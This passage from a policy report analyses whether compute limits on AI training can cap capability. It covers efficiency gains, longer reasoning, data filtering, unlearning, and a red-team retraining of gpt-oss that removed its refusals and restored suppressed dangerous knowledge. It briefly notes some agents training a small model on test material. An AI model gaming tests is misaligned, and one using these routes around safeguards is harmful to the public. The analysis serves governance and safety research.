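Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. In the central estimate, k is 0.168 and b rises by 0.297 a year, so a year of better software does as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This result depends heavily on the form of the equation. An earlier paper by Ho, from 2024, assumed that every company had equally good software at any given time. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that because of this assumption the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the 2024 paper's estimate, an objection Ho calls potentially devastating.

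Other estimates are just as far apart. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach finds a gain of about 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay fixed. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) estimates gains of about 4.5 times a year overall and somewhat below 3 in pretraining loss alone. Ho's own best guess for all training, including post-training, is 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Aaron Scher, the first author of the MIRI draft, guesses 20, with a range of 2 to 200, although the draft cites a threefold gain. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range of 3 to 60, with the upper figure coming from Scher.

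The table applies some of these rates to a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | What a 10^24 run would be worth after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, data and size fixed | 1.6× | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| Ho's 2024 paper, pretraining only | 3× | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| Ho's best guess, all training | 10× | 10^27 |
| Scher's best guess | 20× | 8 × 10^27 |
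| Top of the range in *The Closing Window* | 60× | 2.2 × 10^29 |

If training efficiency improved 1.6-fold a year, a compute limit would remain useful for a decade. If it improved tenfold a year, within three years developers under MIRI's limit would have as much effective compute as Aguirre's much looser cap allows today.

### Why the estimates differ

Scher's figures are high partly because he measures how soon someone can match an existing model with less compute. A developer who is catching up knows the result is possible and can often learn from the leading model directly. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT and took about 3% of the compute. But Ho notes that distillation doesn't raise the highest level anyone can reach. If the largest models so far took 10^25 FLOP,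 imitating them reduces the compute needed to match them, but it doesn't make the next 10^25 FLOP run produce a more capable model.

The MIRI draft leaves existing models in use, so a developer limited to 10^24 FLOP would have much stronger models to imitate from the first day. Its new models could approach the level of the old ones at roughly Scher's rate. Progress beyond that level would be slower, because there would be no stronger model to copy.

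Better data also accounts for much of the gain. Ho observes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if training efficiency rose 10 times a year, the later model's training would be a million times as efficient. The two designs look too similar to explain a gain that large. Between the two releases, companies replaced raw web text with carefully filtered and often AI-generated material aimed at the tasks they cared about. Such data can raise test scores a great deal without improving the model equally at everything else, which is one reason to discount the highest estimates a little.

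*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) questions the high estimates. Its author thinks that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer design that all leading models use, have improved efficiency less than tenfold in total. He checks this against nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Nanochat costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. He splits this 600-fold saving into rough factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from using the hardware better, 5 from better learning algorithms and 8 from better data.

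A FLOP count doesn't depend on the price of chips or how fully a program uses them, so only the last two factors weaken a FLOP limit. Together they multiply to 40 over seven years, or about 1.7 times a year. Patel and Han's factors for data and model design are similar, multiplying to 44 over six years, or about 1.9 times a year. But the nanochat breakdown is partly a guess, and neither comparison covers post-training, which has improved the most since 2024. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to the sceptical post, compares families of published models trained by different recipes. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it finds a gain of at least tenfold without distillation or AI-generated data.

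Some innovations also improve efficiency more as training runs get larger. An earlier paper by Gundlach and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), compared a modern Transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 gives a factor of more than 20,000. By this account, most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 came from the Transformer and from Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text. The gains from both grew as developers' compute budgets increased about fourfold a year.

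If so, a good part of what looks like progress over time is the effect of more compute, and a compute limit would stop that part. But the evidence is thin, because none of the experiments used more than 10^18 FLOP, and the result at 10^23 is an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude.

### Whether progress would slow under a limit

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers how the yearly gain from better training methods changes when compute stops growing. In an invented example, a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain (10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25). If it had trained the 2026 model with only 10^25 FLOP, its 2025 methods might have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match it, a 2.5-fold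 gain. Davidson thinks the difference is small in practice because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute does not grow much in that time.

Small differences in yearly gains add up under a limit meant to last years. Over three years, a 3.3-fold yearly gain compounds to 37-fold, and a 2.5-fold gain to about 16-fold. The gap could widen further if researchers never discovered methods that work only in very large runs. Davidson (2026) allows for this in *Updates from METR report*, writing that progress might be much slower if training compute could not grow, but he notes that METR foresees no such bottleneck.

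Small experiments suggest that progress would continue at some rate under a compute limit. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style models at two sizes, adding published innovations. Those that should help at any scale gave a combined compute-equivalent gain of up to 3.5×. Those that should help mainly at large scale made the smaller models worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger ones. The most important innovations of the past decade, including the Transformer, are in this second group. A compute limit would therefore hold back the kind of innovation that has produced the largest gains, while smaller improvements continued.

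Researchers may need a different amount of compute to discover an innovation than to benefit from it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, traced 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 to the papers that introduced them and estimated the compute used to develop each. All the experiments in the original Transformer paper together took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which is 25,000 times less than MIRI's limit for a single run. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible compute because they are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers could check without training a whole model.

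Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a compute cap. Either a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2 or a cap of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half. Eight H100s is half the size of the largest cluster the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

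Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and the later work to show that a method still works at scale, so the true requirements were higher. But researchers with little compute would learn to use it more carefully. The requirements are also rising, by about 2.5 times a year for innovations that need significant compute. On that trend, the median innovation of this kind would take 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a cap near that level might then slow research noticeably. Unlike Barnett's caps, which apply to everything a researcher does, MIRI's limit applies to each training run, so a laboratory could run any number of small experiments beneath it unless the draft's separate ban on research stopped them.

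The largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Yet 机器之心 reports that the Claude models McCandlish put below 10^26 FLOP, many of them far below, include some that advanced the frontier in 2026. Greater efficiency evidently let Anthropic surpass the models of 2025 with training runs no larger than that year's largest. But Anthropic's research budget was growing, so its example is weak evidence of how fast efficiency would improve if governments also limited experiments. OpenAI's loss curve is also weak evidence, because the trend Cotra and Denain fitted to it does not separate the effects of better methods from those of larger runs.

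A limit would still remove a large part of the growth in effective compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If efficiency also grew threefold a year, effective compute grew fifteenfold a year, or 1.18 orders of magnitude. Freezing training compute would leave 0.48 orders of magnitude a year, about 41% of that growth. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, 59% would remain. So even a perfectly enforced limit would probably remove only about half of the growth, or somewhat more if efficiency gains slowed.

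### Replacing training with longer reasoning

Efficiency gains weaken a limit gradually, but longer reasoning can raise the capability of a finished model at once. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that it could "break" the whole strategy of regulating by training compute. From earlier studies of the exchange between training and inference he took a rule of thumb:

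effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would then have an effective compute of 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 FLOP, roughly 600 times the training limit.

The total compute needed for longer reasoning depends on how often people use it. With a fixed stock of chips, a company that uses a hundred times as much inference per answer can serve only 1% as many requests. A company that wants wide use therefore has a reason to keep reasoning short, at least until it buys more chips. Someone with a single important question has no such reason. By Ord's arithmetic, a model like GPT-4 could write trillions of tokens on one problem before the compute used approached that of training it. A ceiling has to hold in every permitted use, so it could fail on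 that one problem even if ordinary customers never came near it.

Ord noted that many ways of using more inference reach a plateau, after which further computation adds nothing, so a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times its usual inference might waste most of it. But he thought companies were raising the plateau quickly. OpenAI had shown that its o3 model could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model, on a set of visual puzzles.

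Governments could try to count inference towards the limit. Ord warns that this would change what they regulate, because the same model would be legal or illegal depending on how someone used it. He instead suggests a lower training threshold for models trained to benefit from long reasoning.

### A test of the exchange

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) checked Ord's argument against public test results during a fellowship at MIRI. He matched scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates models, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The four benchmarks covered science questions (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics (AIME 2025), reasoning over long documents, and expert questions on a broad range of subjects (Humanity's Last Exam). For each benchmark, he sorted the results into eight bands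 by the number of tokens the models had written, then averaged the ten best scores in each band.

For models from every half-year he examined, the scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off. When he separated the models by training compute, those with more training scored higher at every token budget. Both findings count against the idea that enough reasoning can make up for any shortage of training.

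These results don't fully isolate the effect of training compute. Models with more training may also be newer, with better data and more reinforcement learning, which could explain part of their lead. A comparison of two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day avoids most of this problem. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, used nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b and also scored higher at every budget. On SciCode, a hard test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token. On tau2-bench, where a model plays a customer-service agent, the smaller model gained more. Longer reasoning seems to substitute for training best on tasks that a small model can already nearly do.

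As his main result, Ruiloba Portilla reports that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude) to perform as well. In his example, models with less training needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, while those with ten times as much training needed 111,300. That ratio is 14.4 (1.16 orders of magnitude), less than the 25 his main result implies.

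With the correction, longer reasoning looks like a better substitute for training than he reports. His figure of 1.4 happens to agree with Ord's rule, since 1/1.4 is about 0.7. With 1.16, each order of magnitude of inference would be worth 0.86 orders of magnitude of training. Both 1.4 and 1.16 fall within the range of 1 to 2 that earlier researchers had estimated, and one score on one benchmark is not enough to tell which is more accurate.

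Counting tokens probably understates the problem further, because a larger model needs more computation to write each token. Under the usual recipe, a developer with ten times the training compute builds a model with about three times as many parameters, so each token takes about three times as many operations. The smaller model would write 14.4 times as many tokens as the larger one but need only about 4.6 times as much computation, or 0.66 orders of magnitude more. The actual models may differ less in size than this, and Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that tokens are an imprecise measure of inference compute.

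Whatever the exchange rate between training and inference, the plateau in gains from inference protects a compute limit. If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP stops improving after 100 times the usual inference, Ord's rule gives it at most 1.4 extra orders of magnitude of effective compute, and the corrected figure gives it about 1.7. A regulator could allow in advance for this gain of 25 to 50 times. But newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most of the benchmarks they kept improving up to larger budgets than older models did. Ruiloba Portilla had too little data to tell whether this also happens among models with the same amount of training, which is the case that matters under a fixed limit. His analysis also covers only single runs of a benchmark, not repeated sampling and selection of answers.

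Longer reasoning is becoming cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark result has fallen by 5 to 10 times a year for frontier models. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, it attributes about a threefold drop a year to better inference software. This gain is separate from the similar estimate for training. It lets more people afford to reach the plateau but does not raise it.

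### Training a model on longer reasoning

Ord also argues that developers can make the benefit of longer reasoning permanent. They would run a model with a lot of inference, keep its best answers, and train a new model of the same size to give those answers directly. The new model would start from a higher level, so it would do even better when it reasoned for longer, and developers could repeat the process.

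DeepMind used this method in 2017 to train AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Its neural network could suggest a move by running once, but it played much better when combined with a search that ran it thousands of times per move. DeepMind had the combination play against itself, trained the network to predict what the search would choose, and repeated this for 40 days. By then the program had a rating of 5,185 with search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the network reached 3,055, about the level of a professional.

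A limit on the size of the training run would barely restrict this process, because most of the computation goes into generating the answers. Aguirre's method of counting would include that computation. The MIRI draft's limit on post-training would restrict each round of further training, but a developer might still make progress through many small rounds.

Nobody knows how far the process can go with language models. Ord says it might level off quickly, require a larger model at each step, or take years of engineering. The rules of Go also decide who won, while most work has no such clear test of success. Mathematics and programming often allow a similar check, but a model trained on the essays or business plans it rates highest could learn to repeat its own mistakes.

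Ruiloba Portilla considers this argument harder to dismiss than the one about replacing training, but his evidence for it is weaker. He shows that two conditions for the process are in place. Models have been shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute, and smaller models are cheaper to run. The cost of running a standard set of tests at a given level of performance has also fallen by a median factor of 73 a year. But companies would want small, cheap models anyway to serve their customers, so both trends would look the same if no company were training models this way.

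The cost figure is also unstable. A weighted average of the same data gives 32,000 times a year, and leaving out one performance level reduces it to 27. Even a reliable figure would show only that generating training material is getting cheaper, not how much a model learns from it. To test Ord's argument, researchers could train a series of models of the same size with the same training compute, each on the longer reasoning of the one before, and compare them with models trained on ordinary data. If the improvement stopped after two or three rounds, a compute limit would need only a somewhat larger margin. If it continued for ten, the size of a training run would be a poor predictor of what the model could do.

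### How fast the limit would have to fall

To hold capability constant, a regulator would have to divide the limit each year by that year's efficiency gain. The table starts from a limit of 10^24 FLOP and shows how long a training run at each new limit would take on sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Limit after three years | Time on sixteen H100s |
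|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.25 × 10^23 | 3 months |
| 3× | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 6× | 4.6 × 10^21 | 3 days |
| 10× | 10^21 | 17 hours |

The evidence favours planning to cut the compute limit at least threefold every year and being ready to cut it tenfold. Estimates that efficiency roughly doubles each year mostly leave out post-training, while estimates of a twentyfold gain or more describe how fast developers catch up with models that already exist. Regulators cannot realistically lower the limit fast enough to stop capped developers from catching up, so they would have to aim to keep those developers from going much beyond today's best models. Efficiency gains might slow to the lower rates once compute stopped growing, but a regulator who wrongly counted on that would find out only after developers had trained the models the limit was meant to prevent.

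The limit would have to fall further to offset longer reasoning. If the regulator chose the original limit by testing models with short answers, the limit would have to start 25 to 50 times lower to offset a hundredfold increase in inference. After that, it would have to fall by another factor of 5 to 7 each time new methods let models make good use of ten times more reasoning.

Slowing efficiency gains would help more than any single cut to the limit. If MIRI's ban on research reduced the yearly gain from tenfold to twofold, the limit after three years could be 125 times higher for the same capability. Without such a slowdown, the limit would soon fall within the range of ordinary hardware. With tenfold yearly gains, a single H100 could complete a run at the third-year limit in 12 days. *The Closing Window* warns that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer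 graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

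## How far further training and added tools raise a limited model

A limit on pretraining, whether set in FLOP or in loss, leaves developers free to keep training the model afterwards. On 30 November 2026, eight days after Pachocki proposed limits based on loss, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated how much capability developers had been adding at a given loss. Ivanov studied open-weight models, whose pretraining loss outsiders can measure. His sample included every reasoning model with both an ECI score and an available pretrained version, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not fit on his machine. The 19 models in the sample came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and have 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

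### Progress at a fixed pretraining loss

Ivanov fitted a linear equation to the 19 models:

ECI score = a + b × pretraining loss + c × release date

Here c is the number of points by which a model should beat one with the same loss released a year earlier. The best fit is 6.9 points a year, with a 95% range of 4.8 to 9.0. Over the same period, the best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year from all sources, including better pretraining. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52%, with a range of 35% to 75%.

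If a cap froze pretraining loss and everything else continued as before, capability would therefore keep growing at about half its present speed. Covering the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would take almost three years at 6.9 points a year, instead of a year and a half at the present 13.3. Ivanov concludes that a loss cap can at most halve the speed of progress, though the low end of his range would mean a reduction of about two-thirds and the high end only a quarter. He adds that halving may be the right amount of slowdown.

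The estimate is fairly robust to changes in method. Ivanov measured loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended, and got nearly the same result each time. For open-weight models at least, this weakens the suspicion that loss measured on code mainly reflects how much code the developer trained on. Using models from only one company changed the estimate more, but 52% stayed within the margin of error. However, newer models also tend to have lower loss, and with only 19 models the equation could easily attribute some of the gain from better pretraining to release date, or the reverse.

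Ivanov does not know whether his result applies to closed models, which have sometimes gained much faster. The 22-point jump from GPT-4o to o3, at almost the same loss, took eleven months, a rate of 24 points a year. Ivanov's sample contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out the jump from learning to reason at length. Another innovation of that size would let capability under a cap rise faster than it did in his data.

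Open-weight developers can also train on the answers of stronger closed models. Some of the 6.9 points may therefore come from better pretraining at other companies, which a cap on all companies would slow. The shift to reinforcement learning that Kaplan expects under a cap could raise the yearly gain, but companies might run out of ways to improve a fixed pretrained model. Ivanov could not observe either effect, because pretraining was improving throughout the 18 months he studied.

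### Drawing out an ability and creating one

How long the gains can last depends partly on whether post-training draws out abilities the pretrained model already has or creates new ones. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines the difference using a model's "accessible support", the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a limited budget of attempts and training. Making those behaviours more reliable is elicitation, and adding to the set is creation. The budget has to be limited because a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it could produce almost any text.

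In much reinforcement learning, developers reward good answers but also penalise the model for moving far from its original behaviour. Li and Liu show that the best result of such training has a simple form. For a good answer and a bad one,

odds after training = odds before training × e^(reward advantage / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a correct answer earns one more point than a wrong one, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds by e^10, or about 22,000, and the model solves the problem 96% of the time. If it had originally solved the problem once in a trillion attempts, the same training would bring it to about once in 45 million. On a test, the model in the first case would seem to have gained a new ability, although a patient user could have got the answer from it before.

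Some solutions need a long series of unlikely steps, so a complete one practically never appears in ordinary sampling. Developers can still reach them by saving promising partial solutions and building on them, by rewarding correct intermediate steps, or by giving the model tools and information it lacked. Li and Liu count this as creating an ability. They accept that reinforcement learning can contribute, but usually only when combined with such methods. Training on examples can also create an ability if the examples come from a stronger model or a search.

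A ceiling has to hold against both kinds of gain, but gains from elicitation are easier to foresee. Testers could give a pretrained model thousands of attempts at each task and assume that later training will make it reliable at any task it solves even once. They have no comparable test for abilities that depend on a search method or source of information nobody has tried yet. The boundary between the two kinds of gain is somewhat vague because it moves with the number of attempts. Li and Liu offer an argument without experiments.

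Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked at what post-training had achieved in practice. They collected results for about 5,000 models and tested more than 2,000 others. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of post-trained models exceed. They then checked whether the same boundary held for models released later. The table gives their estimates for 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft.

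| Test | Attainable score at 10^24 FLOP | Boundary over time |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83% | Some movement |
| Mixed hard reasoning (BBH) | 70% | Stable |
| Broad expert knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 56% | Stable |
| Difficult mathematics (MATH Level 5) | 54% | Rising |
| Multi-step reasoning about stories (MUSR) | 54% | Stable |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42% | Stable |

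On the four stable tests, pretraining compute alone predicted the best scores of the next generation of models, with coverage within about two percentage points of the intended level. It did not predict the best mathematics scores this well. The attainable score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% in mathematics, but only from 15% to 52% on the knowledge test. Developers now train small models on far more text than they used to, so this comparison does not hold pretraining constant. When Zhang and colleagues compared newer models by compute, they found that the attainable mathematics score had risen mainly among those with the most compute.

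These results suggest that limiting pretraining restricts a model's knowledge more than its reasoning. Pretrained models were already close to the best post-trained models on the knowledge test but far below them in mathematics. This adds to the concern about recursive self-improvement, because computers can often check the results of programming and experiments, as they can in mathematics, so further training may improve those skills too. The boundaries also reflect only what developers had achieved so far, and a new training method could raise them.

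### Leaving a dangerous subject out of training

Because knowledge depends heavily on pretraining, a developer can try to cap a model's knowledge of one dangerous subject by keeping it out of the training text, and let the model improve at everything else. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with knowledge related to biological threats. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They flagged suspect documents with a list of keywords, and in one version used a small classifier to choose which of these to discard from the last stage of training. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage. Filtering with the classifier used less than 1% of the training compute, and O'Brien and colleagues detected no loss of unrelated abilities.

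O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models scored no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. The researchers then fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance at the end, while earlier protections added after pretraining have generally failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid the protection used for comparison.

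This is the strongest evidence that a ceiling on one subject can survive in an open-weight model, but the attack was small. Its 305 million tokens were about 0.06% of the original training text. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands, and they think good training material may be harder to obtain than compute. The research dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. A cap on post-training would add little protection here, since the MIRI draft allows runs of up to 10^23 FLOP, roughly four times what it took to train one of these models originally.

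When given a passage that contained the answer, the filtered models also did well on questions they could not otherwise answer. Circuit breaking, a second protection that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous material, largely prevented this. But none of the protections, alone or together, withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, while preserving biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With whole documents removed, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. The filtered models scored near chance on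 two sets of medical exam questions and did slightly worse in biology, but showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

Rathi and Radford found that this factor grew as they trained larger models, which is encouraging for filtering leading models. But the larger models were less resistant to fine-tuning, since an attacker needed a smaller share of the original training compute to restore their medical ability. Neither team tested a model close to the size of a leading one, so the resistance of a filtered model at that scale is unknown.

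How well filtering training data limits a model also depends on whether an attacker can find closely related data. Evo 2 is an open-weight model of genetic sequences whose developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that brief fine-tuning on some of the missing viruses quickly improved the model's predictions for close relatives it had not been trained on. Fine-tuning helped much less with distant relatives, and in one case hardly at all. A filter therefore has to remove closely related material as well, so the model loses more useful knowledge.

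Some abilities are learned from too much of the training text to be filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small part of the training text, and they found it inadequate against general tendencies such as producing abusive language. Finding security flaws and doing AI research both draw on ordinary programming skill, so a developer could hardly remove the text that teaches them and still have a model the booking company would want to buy.

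### Removing knowledge afterwards

Retraining a large model from scratch for each forbidden subject would be expensive, so researchers have also tried to remove knowledge from finished models, which they call unlearning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how models work internally, discusses the view that safety training often adds only a suppressive "wrapper" around abilities that remain. Much of the evidence suggests that unlearning does the same.

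The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the dangerous abilities that a leading unlearning method had suppressed. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), by contrast, unrelated examples did not restore the suppressed knowledge, but a small number of relevant ones restored it completely, and examples about biology also brought back knowledge of cybersecurity. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), none of the unlearning methods tested could prevent relearning once the attacker had tried enough training settings.

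In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), modest retraining undid much of the effect of two unlearning methods, raising accuracy on the forgotten subjects by 27 and 30 percentage points. Some other models recovered little of the knowledge, but only because unlearning had already ruined their general behaviour. A regulator who checked only whether forbidden knowledge came back might wrongly conclude that these damaged models were safe.

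Rathi and Radford compared filtering training data with unlearning. Restoring medical ability to their largest model took 13 times as many tokens after they filtered out individual words as it did after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as many after they filtered out whole documents.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests a method that falls between filtering and unlearning. The method steers knowledge of a chosen subject into designated parameters during training, so that the developer can remove that knowledge afterwards. In small experiments, including one that removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, it gave a better trade-off than filtering between removing the target knowledge and keeping the rest. The removal also withstood fine-tuning better than ordinary unlearning did, but the method made training somewhat less efficient.

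*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a mathematical example of a model that contains no information about a dataset, yet recovers the related ability in a single training step. Proof that a developer has removed knowledge from a model therefore doesn't show how quickly someone could restore it. An inspector would probably still have to attack each model to find out.

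### Retraining an open-weight model for the worst case

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its staff tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars of computing time, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's reinforcement learning methods, first to stop the model refusing requests and then to improve its abilities in biology and cybersecurity.

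The model's refusals were easy to remove, and refusal rates fell to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. Its scores then rose substantially on several biology tests, mostly because it no longer refused and had become better at using a web browser. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests, trailed it on the others, and performed about as well as o3 on a set of outside tests.

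Training for cybersecurity helped much less. The retrained model did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error, and it solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work on its own, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that more training on security problems added little.

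OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded neither version had reached the level OpenAI calls High capability. In biology, a model at this level could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The result is moderately reassuring for a capability ceiling, since an outsider with a large budget may not be able to improve a model much if its developer has already trained it extensively.

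This result is reassuring only about the methods of 2025, because anyone can now retrain the model with methods invented since. Wallace and colleagues also say the gains might have been larger if they had put back the dangerous documents that OpenAI filtered out of pretraining. OpenAI had also halved the amount of some other biology data, apparently with little effect, since its model o4-mini, which had no such reduction, was about as good at both biology and general tasks. Reducing the data on a subject seems to limit a model much less than removing it.

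Less thoroughly trained models have far more room to improve, and AI agents can now do much of the work of improving them. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, gave agents a small pretrained model and ten hours on four AI chips, few enough to escape monitoring under the MIRI draft. The model initially averaged 5% on tests of school mathematics, programming and competition mathematics. Claude Opus 4.6, working alone in the coding agent Claude Code, raised this to 33%. The official post-trained version of the same model scored 63%, so the agent closed about 49% of the gap. Under a limit on pretraining, a raw open-weight model could therefore still be improved a lot, and achieving a good part of that improvement no longer takes an expert.

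### What scaffolds add

People can also improve a model without changing its parameters. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and ways of generating training data. Most of the techniques improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning, where used, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

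By that measure, a good technique could make a model trained at a limit of 10^24 FLOP perform on some task like one trained with 5 × 10^24 or even 2 × 10^25. These factors come from published results on different tasks, so they can't simply be multiplied. They also date from when developers had only begun to train models to use tools and reason at length. Some of the abilities that a scaffold added in 2023 are now trained into the model before release.

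In a more recent comparison, Lim and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a journal for its plans and results, a library of advice on training methods, and a second agent that examined each version of the small model and suggested changes. With these additions, Opus closed 75% of the gap in ten hours, compared with 49% in the same time without them. The second agent contributed most, and without it the figure fell to 57%.

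| Test of the small model | Opus working alone | Opus with the added scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 65% | 77% |
| Programming | 32% | 63% |

The scaffold helped Opus carry out its plan but did not get it to choose a better one. Opus followed all 22 of the second agent's suggestions for improving its current approach and none of the 21 for changing the approach. With the scaffold, it used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens as it had alone. On the hardest test, it used about 14 million more tokens and solved one more problem, which could have been chance. When a person told the agent once, halfway through, to change its approach, results were up to 17 points better than when the agent was left to continue.

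Lim and colleagues ran each version only three times, and they chose Opus 4.6 because newer models gave less consistent results or trained the small model on test material. Their findings still support part of the argument that the underlying model is the main constraint. Better organisation got considerably more work out of Opus but did not fix a weakness in its judgement that a person could correct with one sentence.

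Wallace and colleagues found that some common techniques helped even less. Taking the most common of many answers did not improve their retrained model's biology scores. In cybersecurity, neither training on successful examples nor letting the model choose among several next steps added more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts could have helped more. The researchers estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if given 367 attempts at each. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

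The benefit of a particular tool varies just as much by subject. Web browsing accounted for a good part of the retrained model's progress in biology, where the model needed facts. In cybersecurity, the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. One standard allowance for tools in a ceiling would therefore be too large for some subjects and too small for others.

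### Withholding tools

A tool restriction works best when the model cannot do without the tool. A model without web access cannot look up a subject it never learned, and one without network access cannot attack a distant computer. A model that cannot run programs also loses a way to check its own work. If no one could run the tests in the booking example, the engineer would have to choose among the ten repairs mostly by guessing, and the chance of success would fall from 89% back towards 20%.

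However, the engineer can run the tests without the developer's permission. A model takes in and produces text, so a short program on the customer's computer can carry out the commands it writes and send back the results. Users can also supply missing knowledge without permission. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could filter a closed model and let only trusted users connect it to a database on the dangerous subject. But any other user who had the right documents could paste them into a request unless the developer detected and blocked it. If the documents were easy to find, the model might add little to what the user could already read.

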